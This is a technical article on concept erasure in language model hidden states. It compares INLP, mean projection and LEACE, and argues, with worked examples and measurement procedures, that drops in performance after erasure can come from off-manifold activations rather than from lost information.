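# Off-manifold activations produced by projecting concepts out of hidden states

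## Two explanations for a drop in performance after erasure

Concept erasure is an experimental technique for finding out which of the properties recorded inside neural networks, especially language models, contribute to their behaviour. A researcher picks a property of the input, such as a word's part of speech, and edits the network's internal state until a simple classifier can no longer read the property from it, then checks whether the network still does its task. The result is hard to interpret because an edited state can be unlike anything the network computes on ordinary text, and the network may fail on such a state whatever information the state contains.

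### Hidden states, probes and projections

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a vector h of d numbers for every token, where d is typically in the hundreds or thousands. This vector is called the token's hidden state, or activation. Later layers take these hidden states as input, so editing them changes what the rest of the network receives. Natural activations are the hidden states that an unmodified model produces on ordinary inputs.

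In this literature, a concept is a labelled property of the input, and a probe is a classifier trained to predict the concept from hidden states. A linear probe has the form ŷ = softmax(Wh + b), where h is the hidden state, W holds one row of weights per label, b holds constants, and softmax turns the resulting scores into probabilities. High accuracy shows that the hidden state contains the information, but not that the network uses it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* that a hidden state can contain information left over from earlier processing that no later computation uses.

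To test for use, researchers remove the concept. Let U be a matrix with d rows and k columns, whose columns are mutually perpendicular vectors of length one, and suppose that the concept shows in the directions they span. The edited state is

h' = (I − UUᵀ)h.

The product Uᵀh gives the coordinates of h along the k directions, UUᵀh is the part of h that lies in their span, and the formula subtracts that part. The erasure has rank k. For a single direction w of any length, the formula becomes h' = h − (wᵀh / ‖w‖²)w. For example, if h = (3, 1) and w = (1, 1), then wᵀh = 4 and ‖w‖² = 2, so the projection subtracts (2, 2) and leaves (1, −1), which is perpendicular to w.

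After the projection, a linear probe whose weight rows all lie in the span of U computes the same scores, b, for every input, so its prediction never changes. Other probes may still recover the concept, which is why one common eraser, iterative nullspace projection (INLP), repeatedly trains new probes and projects out their directions until new probes fail. The projection sets each state's component along U to zero and leaves the perpendicular component unchanged. We can't tell from the algebra alone whether any natural activation has a zero component along U.

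### The inference of amnesic probing

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) turned this edit into a test of whether a model uses a property in *Amnesic Probing*, which gave the method its name. Their intuition is that if a model uses a property for a task, removing the property should make the model worse at the task. Little or no effect suggests that the property contributes little. They applied the test to BERT, a language model that predicts words from their context.

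Researchers have since become more careful about concluding from unchanged performance that a model doesn't use the removed information. Barez and colleagues warn that the same information may reach the output by another route. They still read a substantial drop as a sign that the removed information contributes causally, but add that imperfect erasure confounds this reading because it can leave traces of the concept or damage other concepts.

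A model that uses a concept should perform worse when that concept is erased. The reverse inference, from a drop in performance to use of the concept, holds only if nothing else about the edit could have caused the drop. Elazar and colleagues acknowledge that any modification of the representation may lower performance, whether or not it removes information that the task needs. They designed controls for this reason, and the dispute since then has largely been about how much such controls rule out.

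### What the two explanations predict

The lost-information explanation is that performance dropped because the model uses the erased concept. The distribution-shift explanation is that it dropped because later layers received hidden states unlike any natural activation, and training never constrained how they respond to such states. Both explanations can be true in the same experiment, each accounting for part of the drop.

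The two explanations differ on what the damage should depend on. If lost information is the cause, any edit that removes the concept equally well should do comparable damage, wherever the edited states end up in activation space. Changing the concept's value while keeping the state natural should also change the output. If the shift away from natural activations is the cause, the damage should depend on where the edited states end up. An edit that removes the same information but keeps the states close to natural activations should do little harm, and performance should recover when later layers have had a chance to adapt to the edited states.

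Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) described this problem for input features, before amnesic probing, in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. They took an image classifier that scored 76.68% on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and replaced a random 90% of each image's input features with a constant. Accuracy fell to 0.5%. They then trained the same architecture from scratch on images degraded in the same way, and it reached 63.53%. The remaining tenth of the features therefore held enough information for most of the original performance, so the fall to 0.5% greatly overstates how much information was lost. However, the comparison does not cleanly separate the two explanations for the drop, because the retrained network is a different network and may have learned to use surviving pixels that the original ignored, as Hooker and colleagues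 partly acknowledge.

*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) divides the damage from ablation, the replacement of a component's output with another value, into two kinds. "Deletion" is the loss of information about the input. "Spoofing" is the insertion of misleading information, which may cause the model to treat one input as another or may produce a combination that never occurred in training. To separate the two, the paper finds the constant replacement value that harms the model least. Every constant removes all the component's information about the input, so any extra damage from another constant must come from spoofing. For the median component in GPT-2-small, on a task of completing sentences with the right name, the best constant did 11.1% as much damage as replacing the output with zero and 33.0% as much as replacing it with its mean.

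These figures concern whole attention heads and layer blocks, which are much larger than the subspace of one concept, so they do not carry over directly to erasure. But they make it hard to assume that deletion causes most of the drop. Spoofing can also occur without distribution shift. For example, suppose a concept naturally takes the values 0 and 1 along some direction. Projecting that direction out sets every state to 0, which may be an ordinary value, and the model then treats every input as a member of one class. The edit removes the information about the concept and also gives the model a false value for every input whose true value was 1.

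An eraser can also remove more than its target. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) calls this "collateral damage" and notes that more powerful interventions may cause more of it. *LEACE* (2023) raises the same objection to INLP, since an experimenter can hardly attribute the effect to one concept once an eraser has removed hundreds of dimensions. In such a case, the model may well have lost information it uses, but about something other than the concept under study.

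### Three meanings of "off-manifold"

Researchers often call the states behind the distribution-shift explanation off-manifold, meaning roughly that they lie outside the region of activation space that natural activations occupy. In geometry, "manifold" implies a smooth surface, but the explanation doesn't require one. "Off-manifold" can mean three things, each requiring different evidence: that the state is absent from the researcher's sample, that it is improbable under the natural distribution, or that no natural input can produce it.

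Absence from the sample is the easiest to establish and the least informative, since a new natural activation is normally absent too. A common way to draw a boundary around the sample is to take its convex hull, the set of all weighted averages of the sampled points. Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021) argue in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* that in datasets with more than about 100 dimensions, a new sample almost surely falls outside the hull of the old ones. If that also holds for hidden states, being outside the hull does little to distinguish an erased state from a natural one.

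A point can have high density under a distribution even though samples almost never fall near it. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (2019) explains this with a standard Gaussian distribution in d dimensions. Its density is highest at the mean, yet nearly all samples lie at a distance of about √d from the mean, which is roughly 28 when d is 768. *Perfect density models cannot guarantee anomaly detection* (2020) describes the same mismatch between regions of high density and the points one would accept as normal. Projecting directions out of states drawn from a standard Gaussian moves them towards the mean, so a test based on density alone would rate the erased states as more normal than the originals.

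Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) use a stricter criterion in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*. They call an edited state divergent if it lies outside the support of the natural distribution, roughly the region where natural states can occur. They apply this by class, so a state meant to become a class A state must lie where natural class A states lie. Erasure has no target class, so the obvious reference is the support over all ordinary inputs.

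The claim that no input can produce the state covers every possible prompt, including strings of nonsense. In *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) prove a result of this kind for steering, in which an experimenter adds a fixed vector to the hidden states. Prompts are finite strings over a finite vocabulary, so they can produce only countably many states in a continuous space. Under the paper's assumptions, a steered state is almost surely not one of them.

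The proof covers added vectors but not projections. An informal argument extends it to projections, since a natural state could equal an erased one only if its component along every removed direction were exactly zero. The proof also rules out only exact equality, so some prompt might still produce a state extremely close to the edited one. And because the result holds for a random steering vector of any length, it applies even to edits too small to affect later layers. States that no prompt can exactly produce are therefore too common for this property to explain a drop in accuracy.

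Neuroscientists use an even narrower meaning. *Perturbing low dimensional activity manifolds in spiking neuronal networks* defines the manifold as the linear subspace spanned by the main patterns of neural activity, and an outside-manifold perturbation as one that changes that subspace. Under this definition, an erasure whose directions lie within the span of the natural activations stays on the manifold.

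The distribution-shift explanation requires that erasure produce roughly improbable hidden states and that the change affect later layers. Unusual states can be harmless. Grant and colleagues give the example of a displacement that becomes zero when multiplied by the next layer's weights.

### A network that ignores the concept and fails without it

A network with two-dimensional hidden states shows how far the inference can go wrong. The natural states are the four points (±1, ±1), all equally common. The concept is the sign of x₁ and the correct answer is the sign of x₂. ReLU is the standard function that returns its argument when positive and zero otherwise. The network computes

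g = ReLU(1 − ReLU(2x₁) − ReLU(−2x₁)), output = x₂ − 2g,

and the sign of the output is its answer.

When x₁ is 1 or −1, one of the inner terms is 2 and the other is 0, so the input to the outer ReLU is 1 − 2 = −1 and g is 0. The output is therefore x₂, and accuracy is 100%. Erasing the concept with U = (1, 0)ᵀ gives h' = (0, x₂). Both inner terms are then 0, so the input to the outer ReLU is 1 and g is 1.

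| Natural state | g | Output | Erased state | g | Output | Answer after erasure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 0 | 1 | (0, 1) | 1 | −1 | wrong |
| (1, −1) | 0 | −1 | (0, −1) | 1 | −3 | right |
| (−1, 1) | 0 | 1 | (0, 1) | 1 | −1 | wrong |
| (−1, −1) | 0 | −1 | (0, −1) | 1 | −3 | right |

Accuracy falls to 50%, which is chance, even though the output never depends on the sign of x₁. Replacing x₁ by −x₁ swaps the two inner terms and leaves g unchanged, on natural states and all others. Someone following the reasoning of amnesic probing would wrongly conclude from the drop that the network relied heavily on that sign. The drop also can't be blamed on a flawed erasure, because no probe of any kind can recover the concept from (0, x₂), and the coordinate that carries the correct answer is intact.

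The drop in accuracy depends entirely on the value given to x₁. Suppose the experimenter sets x₁ to a constant c instead of zero. When x₂ = 1 and |c| is below ½, the output is 4|c| − 1, which is positive once |c| exceeds ¼. When x₂ = −1, the output is always negative. Every constant erases the concept equally well, yet accuracy is 100% when |c| is above ¼ and 50% when it is below. The best constant does not reduce accuracy, so in Li and Janson's terms the whole drop from setting x₁ to zero is spoofing.

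The erased states are off-manifold in all three of the senses above, because they are absent from any sample, have probability zero, and by construction are not produced by any input. Some plausible tests would still classify them as on-manifold. A convex hull test would accept (0, 1), which lies midway between (1, 1) and (−1, 1) and is therefore in the convex hull of the natural points. A density test could accept the erased states too, since a Gaussian fitted to the four natural points has mean zero and unit variance in each direction, and its density is about 1.65 times higher at the erased points than at the natural ones.

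The network is contrived and proves only that such a failure is possible. But ordinary training would not remove the fault, because g's outer ReLU is off on every natural state, so g is zero there and no gradient from the task loss passes through it. Grant and colleagues construct a comparable ReLU circuit in which an edit activates a unit that is inactive on natural inputs, an example of what they call a hidden pathway.

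Several comparisons would expose the error here. Swapping x₁ between natural inputs changes the concept but keeps every state natural, and the output stays the same. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024) found such counterfactual replacements more reliable in general than concept removal. Retraining the final step on erased states would restore full accuracy, since the outputs −1 and −3 are easy to tell apart. Recording which units become active only after the edit would identify g. The usual control, which removes a random direction of equal rank, is less dependable. If the network had hundreds of further coordinates, removing a random direction would barely change x₁ and g would stay at zero. The control would then leave accuracy unchanged, which would seem to confirm that the concept mattered. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or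 LEACE* (2025) combines random removal with a test that gives the concept's labels back, and treats the two together as evidence that missing information caused the drop, rather than other "artifacts of the modification". In the four-point network, later layers retrained with the labels could recover without using them, so the test should be compared with retraining without the labels.

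## Choosing an eraser and knowing where it moves the activations

Most erasure experiments use INLP, mean projection or LEACE. Each method fits a linear map to a sample of concept-labeled hidden states. The methods differ in how many directions they remove and in where they leave the edited states. Both differences affect how much of a later drop in performance could come from distribution shift.

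### Iterative nullspace projection

Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, introduced INLP to remove attributes such as gender from word vectors and from the inputs of classifiers. The procedure is a loop:

1. Train a linear probe to predict the concept from the hidden states.
2. Project every state onto the probe's nullspace, which is the set of vectors perpendicular to all rows of its weight matrix.
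3. Train a new probe on the projected states and project again. Stop when a new probe does no better than guessing the most common label, or after a fixed number of rounds.
4. Combine all the removed directions into a single projection.

A probe for a two-valued concept uses one direction, so n rounds of INLP remove at most n directions. With k classes, each round can remove up to k. When *LEACE* repeated the part-of-speech experiment on BERT with 18 tags, 20 rounds lowered the rank of the hidden states by 360, out of 768 dimensions. The number of directions listed as removed can be larger than the drop in rank. For a finer set of 45 tags, *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* lists 900 removed directions, which is more than the number of dimensions in the space, but the measured rank fell by 440.

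INLP prevents only linear probes from recovering a concept. After Ravfogel and colleagues ran 35 rounds of INLP on word vectors, a linear classifier's accuracy at distinguishing male-biased from female-biased words fell from 100% to 49.3%. A small nonlinear network could still distinguish them with 85.0% accuracy.

Ravfogel and colleagues point out that, for a given probe, an orthogonal projection moves each state to the nearest point of the probe's nullspace and so distorts distances the least. But the experimenter wants every linear probe to fail, including those nobody has trained yet. That is a different requirement, and it can be met with a smaller change to the states.

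### Mean projection

*LEACE* shows that linear probes fail exactly when every class has the same mean hidden state, or equivalently, when no coordinate of the hidden state covaries with the labels. Equal means are sufficient because, for a convex loss such as cross-entropy, a linear probe's average loss is at least what it would be if each state were replaced by the mean of its class. If the class means are equal, this replaces every state with the same point, so the probe can do no better than a constant guess.

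"Fail" here refers to convex losses, not accuracy. Suppose one class has the values −1, −1 and 2 along some direction and the other has 0, 0 and 0. Both means are zero, so a probe trained with cross-entropy learns nothing. A threshold at −0.5 still classifies five of the six points correctly. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) notes that a linear score can also rank members of one group above members of the other more often than chance, even when the group means are equal.

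Mean projection enforces the condition directly. For each class i, the experimenter computes

w_i = (mean of class i) − (mean of all the remaining states),

and then applies the projection (I − UUᵀ)h once, with a U whose columns span the w_i. With k classes there are k such differences, but a weighted sum of them is always zero, so the rank is at most k − 1. For two classes, w₂ is simply −w₁ and the rank is one.

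*Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) compared this single projection with 35 rounds of INLP on gender in word vectors. The single projection blocked linear classifiers about as well and changed fewer of the nearest neighbours of randomly chosen words. Most of INLP's effects appeared after linear classifiers had already stopped working, which suggests that the later rounds mainly removed something other than the concept. But a few extreme states can shift a class mean and tilt the direction that mean projection removes.

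### LEACE

LEACE removes the same differences between class means but also takes account of how the coordinates of the hidden state vary together. The experimenter computes the mean hidden state μ, the covariance matrix Σ of the hidden states, and the matrix Σ_hz of covariances between each coordinate and each label. The eraser is then

r(h) = h − W⁺PW(h − μ).

W now denotes the whitening matrix, the pseudoinverse of Σ^½, rather than the weight matrix of a probe. Multiplying by W rescales and mixes the coordinates so that they are uncorrelated and have equal variance. P is the orthogonal projection onto the column space of WΣ_hz, which contains the directions that covary with the labels after whitening. W⁺, the pseudoinverse of W, undoes the whitening. From right to left, the formula centres the state, whitens it, picks out the part that covaries with the concept, converts that part back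 to the original coordinates and subtracts it.

The rank is again at most k − 1, so LEACE removed only 17 dimensions in the experiment with 18 part-of-speech tags. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* uses LEACE as its main eraser but also describes SPLINCE, a newer variant that preserves the covariance between the hidden states and the labels of a chosen task.

For a two-valued concept, the formula shows how the erasers are related. Let a be the difference between the two class means, and let w = Σ⁻¹a, assuming that Σ has an inverse. Up to scale, w is the weight vector of a linear probe fitted by least squares. Then:

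- One round of INLP with this probe gives h − (wᵀh / wᵀw)w.
- Mean projection gives h − (aᵀh / aᵀa)a.
- LEACE gives h − (wᵀ(h − μ) / wᵀa)a.

INLP measures the state along w, the direction in which the probe detects the concept, and subtracts along the same direction. Mean projection does both along a, the direction in which the class means differ. LEACE measures along w and subtracts along a, which makes it an oblique projection.

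Among all affine maps (a matrix multiplication plus a constant) that equalise the class means, LEACE has the smallest average squared displacement, E‖r(h) − h‖². This remains true if squared length is measured by vᵀMv instead of vᵀv, for any positive-definite matrix M. One map can be best for every M because, in coordinates where M is diagonal, the average squared displacement is a weighted sum with one term per coordinate, and the weights do not affect where each term reaches its minimum.

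The minimum is an average over states, so LEACE may move a particular state further than another eraser would. The minimum also holds only among maps that do not use the label of the state being edited. When the labels are known, *LEACE* derives a smaller edit that shifts each class by the difference between its mean and the overall mean. Most importantly, minimizing the average distance moved does not guarantee that the edited states resemble those the model normally produces.

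### Displacement from removing a constant

The erasers displace states for three separate reasons, and an experimenter can avoid some of them more easily than others.

The easiest to avoid arises when a projection passes through the origin. Any hidden state is the sum of the mean μ and a deviation from it, so the projection (I − UUᵀ)h subtracts both UUᵀμ and UUᵀ(h − μ). The first part is identical for every input and therefore carries no information about any concept. Suppose that the states average 10 along the removed direction, with a standard deviation of 1. Projecting the direction out puts every state ten standard deviations below the average, and the mean squared displacement is 100 + 1 = 101. If the experimenter subtracts only the deviation,

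h' = h − UUᵀ(h − μ),

the mean squared displacement is 1. The two versions differ by a fixed vector, so they leave exactly the same information in the states. INLP and mean projection in their usual forms need this correction, whereas LEACE already includes it.

### Displacement from breaking correlations

Centring does not help with the second source. If the removed coordinate is correlated with others, an orthogonal projection fixes it at one value while the others continue to vary, which produces combinations that natural inputs rarely or never produce. The Mahalanobis distance measures how unusual such a combination is. Its square is

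D²(h) = (h − μ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(h − μ).

When the coordinates are uncorrelated, the squared Mahalanobis distance is the sum of their squared distances from the mean, each measured in units of that coordinate's standard deviation. When they are correlated, it is larger for states that go against the correlation.

Suppose two coordinates have mean 0, variance 1 and correlation 0.9, and a concept's class means differ only in the first. Then D² = (x₁² − 1.8x₁x₂ + x₂²) / 0.19. The state (2, 2) follows the correlation and has a D² of 0.8 / 0.19 = 4.2. Mean projection sets the first coordinate to zero, which gives (0, 2) and raises D² to 4 / 0.19 = 21.1. Neither coordinate of (0, 2) is unusual alone, but when x₂ is 2, x₁ is normally about 1.8 with a standard deviation of 0.44, so a value of 0 is more than four standard deviations too low.

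Here LEACE is r(h) = (0.9x₂, x₂), which replaces the first coordinate with its best linear prediction from the second. The state (2, 2) becomes (1.8, 2), with D² = 0.76 / 0.19 = 4.0.

| Edit | (2, 2) becomes | D² | Mean squared displacement over all states |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (2, 2) | 4.2 | 0 |
| Mean projection | (0, 2) | 21.1 | 1.00 |
| LEACE | (1.8, 2) | 4.0 | 0.19 |
| INLP, one round | (1.89, 2.10) | 4.4 | 0.10 |
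| INLP, two rounds | (0, 0) | 0 | 2.00 |

The rows for INLP assume a probe fitted by least squares, whose weight vector points along (1, −0.9). The first round moves the states very little, but it leaves about two thirds of the distance between the class means, so a second probe can still find the concept. The second round removes the only remaining direction, so nothing in the states survives. INLP may need many rounds partly because the direction a probe uses is usually not the direction in which the class means differ. *Shielded Representations* (2023) describes how each projection shrinks the states until, after enough rounds, they are reduced to zero.

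The last row also shows that a low Mahalanobis distance can be misleading. After two rounds every state is exactly at the mean, so its distance is zero even though it has lost all the information that distinguished it from other states. LEACE has a milder version of this problem. In whitened coordinates it is an orthogonal projection towards the mean, so it can never increase D² when the experimenter computes D² with the same μ and Σ that define the eraser. A low value after LEACE is therefore no evidence that the edited states are natural. In the example, the edited states all lie exactly on the line x₁ = 0.9x₂, while natural states scatter around it.

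The damage from an orthogonal projection grows quickly as correlations get stronger. At a correlation of 0.99, mean projection would raise D² for the state (2, 2) from 4.0 to 201. Real networks may be closer to this case. Li and Janson observe that the other neurons in a layer usually determine a neuron's value almost completely, so nearly any replacement value produces a combination with probability density close to zero.

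Comparing mean projection with LEACE is also a useful test. Both maps send the same differences between states to zero, those in the span of the class-mean differences. Anyone who knows the fitted maps can therefore compute either output from the other, as with (0, x₂) and (0.9x₂, x₂) in the example. If the experimenter fits both maps to the same data and applies each at one layer, the edited states contain the same information, so any difference in the resulting damage must come from where the states end up and how later layers respond to them.

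*LEACE* compares the LEACE method with an orthogonal projection called SAL, using each to erase part of speech from the inputs to every layer of seven language models. In its full-rank form, SAL removes the same span as mean projection. Unlike LEACE, it doesn't correct for the mean or adjust for correlations. In the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, the loss was 0.69 bits per byte without an edit, 1.73 with LEACE and 3.24 with SAL. SAL increased the loss more than LEACE in all seven models, and *LEACE* concludes that an experimenter who used only SAL would have overestimated the effect of part of speech.

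*LEACE* attributes SAL's extra damage to the loss of other useful features. That can't explain the difference at a single layer, because SAL and LEACE preserve the same information there. This argument doesn't fully apply to the whole experiment, since after the first edited layer the erasers act on different states and may remove different directions. Still, displacement probably caused a large part of SAL's effect. Single-layer experiments on BERT also find less damage from LEACE than from mean projection. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* recommends starting with mean projection because it takes less computation, and adding LEACE if the controls look doubtful. Running both from the start seems better if distribution shift is the concern, because the gap between their results is direct evidence of it.

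### Displacement from merging the classes

The third source remains even with LEACE. Linear probes fail only if the class means coincide, so any eraser that makes them fail must merge those means. LEACE moves them all to μ, the mean of all the activations. If natural activations form a separate cluster for each class, the edited states gather around a point between the clusters, where natural activations may be rare. The edited states can still resemble natural activations if the clusters overlap heavily.

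Some concepts have naturally occurring neutral cases. The word vectors that Ravfogel and colleagues used included 7,500 with almost no component along the gender direction, so a word vector without gender information has natural counterparts. Part of speech has no neutral case, because every word in a sentence is a noun, a verb or a member of some other class. Training therefore never presents the later layers with a word that has no part of speech. A model may represent uncertainty about an ambiguous word with an intermediate state, but uncertainty between noun and verb is different from an average over all 18 tags.

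The network from the previous section, with natural states at (±1, ±1), isolates this source. The states have mean zero and their coordinates are uncorrelated, so the first two sources are absent. LEACE and mean projection therefore both map a state to (0, x₂), which activates the unit that ruins the output.

An eraser can avoid the empty middle by moving every state into one of the existing classes, but this gives the model false information. A small example from *LEACE* shows the trade-off. The natural states are (1, 2), (1, 0), (−1, 0) and (−1, −2), the concept z is 1 or −1, and the second coordinate equals the first plus z. An orthogonal projection sets the second coordinate to zero, with a mean squared displacement of 2. LEACE sets it equal to the first coordinate, with a mean squared displacement of 1.

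*LEACE* uses the example to show that its oblique projection makes a smaller edit than the orthogonal one. However, the orthogonal projection always gives (1, 0) or (−1, 0), which occur naturally, whereas LEACE gives (1, 1) or (−1, −1), which never do. LEACE therefore passes an impossible state to the later layers. The orthogonal projection passes a misleading one, because it turns (1, 2), where z is 1, into (1, 0), where z is −1. These are the two forms of spoofing that Li and Janson describe. Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar (2026), in *MANCE*, propose erasers that restrict each edit to directions in which nearby natural states vary.

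### Which constant to put in place of the removed component

An orthogonal projection does not have to set the removed coordinates to zero. The general form is

h' = (I − UUᵀ)h + Uc,

where c holds one constant for each removed direction. Setting c = 0 gives the plain projection and c = Uᵀμ gives the version centred on the mean. Every choice of c removes the same information.

Among constants, the mean gives the smallest average squared displacement, but it is not always the least harmful. In *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) removed growing numbers of feature maps from convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small labelled images. Fixing the maps at zero did significantly less damage than fixing them at their means, so they used zero in all their other experiments. They did not test why, but a likely reason is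 that their networks used ReLU units, which often output zero and may seldom output their mean.

A direction in a transformer's hidden states has no comparable resting value. In Li and Janson's results for GPT-2-small, by contrast, setting a component to zero typically does more damage than setting it to its mean. The best constant therefore depends on the network and on what its later layers encountered in training. Li and Janson add that training with dropout, which randomly sets components to zero, can teach later layers to treat zero as a sign that a component is missing.

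Their method, optimal ablation, uses the least harmful constant. For a component with value A(x) on input x, this is

a* = argmin over a of E[L(M(x with A(x) replaced by a), M(x))],

where M is the model and L measures how far its output moves from what it was before the edit. No random replacement that is independent of the input can do better. The loss from a random replacement is an average of the losses from the constants it might draw, and an average is never below the smallest value in it. This covers resampling, in which the experimenter inserts the component's value from another randomly chosen input. On the name-completion task, the optimal constant did 17.7% as much damage as resampling for the median component.

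Li and Janson also compared each method with counterfactual replacement, which takes the component's value from the same sentence with different names. Across components, the damage from optimal ablation had a rank correlation of 0.907 with the damage from counterfactual replacement, compared with 0.825 for mean ablation and 0.590 for zero ablation. The choice of constant can therefore change both which components appear important and how important they appear.

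Researchers search for a* by gradient descent, usually starting from the mean, because it has no closed formula. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, gives a recipe that uses batches of 20 examples and at most 1,000 steps. It measures the loss on validation data every 50 steps and stops if there is no improvement after 150 steps. It uses the ordinary language-modelling loss on the task, whereas Li and Janson compare the edited model with the unedited one. To apply the method to an erased concept, the experimenter would keep U fixed and optimise only c.

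Li and Janson note that when a component always carries strong and exact information, optimising the constant may fail because no value is neutral between inputs. This may be true of part of speech, where the best constant might just represent the tag that does the least harm when applied to every word. Li and Janson also warn that the optimised constant may activate mechanisms that the model did not previously use for the task, though they think this is unlikely for complex tasks.

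Their proof also doesn't show that an optimal constant beats LEACE, because it covers only replacements that are independent of the input. LEACE replaces the removed coordinate with a prediction from the remaining coordinates. In the correlated example it inserts 0.9x₂, which adds no information beyond x₂ but varies with it, preserving a correlation that no constant can preserve.

### Fitting erasers for several layers

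Information erased at one layer can still reach the output by another route, so the experimenter may want to erase the concept at every layer. *LEACE* explains why fitting an eraser to the natural hidden states at each layer and then applying them all together may fail. An edit at one layer changes the hidden states at every later layer, and with them the class means and covariances. An eraser fitted to natural states at layer 5 removes the differences between class means that existed there before layers 1 to 4 were edited, but after those edits the differences may lie in other directions.

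The solution is to fit the erasers in order, a procedure that *LEACE* calls concept scrubbing:

1. Compute the hidden states at the first layer and fit an eraser to them.
2. Apply the eraser and pass the edited states to the next layer.
3. Fit the next eraser to the states that result, apply it, and continue to the last layer.

For the LLaMA and Pythia models, *LEACE* used about four million tokens to fit the erasers and another four million or so to evaluate them. Storing the intermediate states took up to 500 gigabytes. Recomputing them for each layer avoids this storage, but the amount of computation then grows with the square of the number of layers. INLP is unsuitable for this procedure because it removes so many dimensions at each layer that the model's output becomes gibberish.

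Fitting in sequence ensures that the concept is linearly unreadable at each edited point, but it weakens the other guarantees. From the second layer on, μ and Σ describe states that earlier edits have already changed. LEACE then makes the smallest edit relative to those states, which may already be far from natural ones, and the displacement can build up from layer to layer.

In early runs of concept scrubbing, the hidden states at certain layers of some models grew without limit until the computation returned invalid numbers. *LEACE* attributes the problem to the oblique projection, which can lengthen a state. In the correlated example, it turns (0, 2), with length 2, into (1.8, 2), with length 2.7. An orthogonal projection through the origin cannot lengthen a state, and SAL never caused the problem.

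*LEACE* remedies this by checking whether an eraser would increase the total variance of the states and, if so, blending it with the orthogonal projection until the variance matches its original value. The blend still equalises the class means. In exact arithmetic, LEACE can't increase the total variance of the states used to fit it, so the growth presumably came from numerical error or from states unlike those in the fitting sample. An experimenter who scrubs several layers should therefore compare the edited states at each layer with those from an unmodified run.

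## Measuring how far erased activations lie from natural ones

A hidden state can end up where natural states never occur even if it moves much less than it would if a noun's state were replaced with a verb's, which is also a natural state. The experimenter therefore needs to compare erased states with natural ones and know how much natural states differ from each other.

### Comparing erased and natural activations

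The comparison takes five steps:

1. Divide the inputs into three sets, keeping each document whole because tokens from the same document tend to have similar states. Fit the eraser on one set, store the natural states of another as a reference sample, and keep the remaining set for testing.
2. Run the test inputs through the unmodified model and score each state against the reference sample. These natural-to-natural scores are the baseline.
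3. Erase the concept from the same test states and score them again.
4. Count how many erased states fall outside the baseline's 5th to 95th percentiles. For natural states the figure is 10%.
5. Repeat the comparison for each class and token position, before and after the layer's normalisation, and at later layers.

*Mitigating Manifold Departure* (2026) uses a similar threshold for models that process images and text. It scores a state by its average distance to the k nearest states in a reference bank, and calls the state off-manifold if this score is above a chosen quantile of the scores for states in the bank. A state in the bank should not count as its own neighbour, or the threshold will be too low. For erased states, the score also needs a lower limit, because projecting directions out can bring states unusually close to the others.

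The test inputs must be separate from the reference inputs, as an idealised case shows. Suppose hidden states have 768 uncorrelated coordinates, each with variance 1. Two unrelated states are then about √(2 × 768) = 39.2 apart, but a rank-17 erasure moves a state by only about √17 = 4.1. If the reference sample included the original states, every erased state would have a neighbour about 4 units away and would seem far more natural than an unedited state from a new input.

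Pooling the classes can hide a shift that affects only one of them. If a class makes up 2% of tokens and an eraser moves all its states outside the natural range, the overall share of states outside that range rises by at most two percentage points. Measuring the distance to a state's own class separately from the distance to all natural states also helps. If an erased noun is far from other nouns but as close to verbs as ordinary verbs are, it is not off-manifold, although later layers may now process it as a verb.

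Averaging activations over tokens before measuring shift can hide changes at individual tokens. Opposite displacements at two tokens cancel in the average, but the model processes each token's state separately. Erasing a concept from averaged activations has the same limitation. *A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model* (2026) used LEACE to erase a measure of galaxies' spatial extent from activations averaged over tokens. The R² of a newly trained probe on held-out galaxies fell from 0.903 to about zero, but the paper notes that LEACE's guarantee applies to the averages and doesn't constrain individual tokens.

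### Before and after normalisation, and at later layers

In most recent language models, each attention or feed-forward block takes a normalised copy of the hidden state as input. RMSNorm, a common normalisation method, divides the state by the root mean square of its coordinates and then multiplies each coordinate by a learned constant. Halving a state's length therefore barely changes the next block's input.

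Normalisation can also amplify an edit. Suppose a state is (10, 1) and an eraser removes the first coordinate, leaving (0, 1). If we ignore the learned constants, RMSNorm turns the original into (1.41, 0.14) and the erased state into (0, 1.41). The second coordinate, which the eraser did not change, reaches the next block ten times larger than before. This can happen when a projection through the origin removes a large constant component.

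Measuring before normalisation still matters because the unnormalised state continues to later layers, where each block adds its output to it. If the erased state is shorter, these additions change its direction more than they normally would.

At later layers, the experimenter compares the edited run's states with natural states from the same layer. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, do this for each later feed-forward layer. They take natural activations from inputs on which the model makes the same prediction and find the directions that account for 99% of their variance, up to 256 directions. Their score is the fraction of the edited run's activation that lies outside the span of those directions, averaged over layers. A shift that shrinks from layer to layer is less worrying than one that grows, but even a small remaining shift can alter the output if it lies in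 a direction to which the model is sensitive.

### Norm ratio and cosine similarity

The norm ratio is ‖h'‖ / ‖h‖, the length of the edited state divided by the length of the original. Cosine similarity is hᵀh' / (‖h‖‖h'‖), which equals 1 when the two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular. Both compare the edited state only with its original, so they measure the size of the edit and not whether the result is natural.

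For a plain orthogonal projection, the cosine similarity between the original state h and the edited state h' always equals the norm ratio ‖h'‖ / ‖h‖. The edited state is perpendicular to the part that the eraser removes, so hᵀh' = ‖h'‖², and dividing by ‖h‖‖h'‖ gives the norm ratio. INLP and mean projection in their usual forms are orthogonal projections, so reporting both statistics for them is redundant.

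In the four-point network, erasing the concept turns (1, 1) into (0, 1), which has a cosine similarity of 0.71 to the original. Swapping the concept's value gives (−1, 1), which has a cosine similarity of 0. By this measure the swap is the larger change, even though only the swap produces a natural state.

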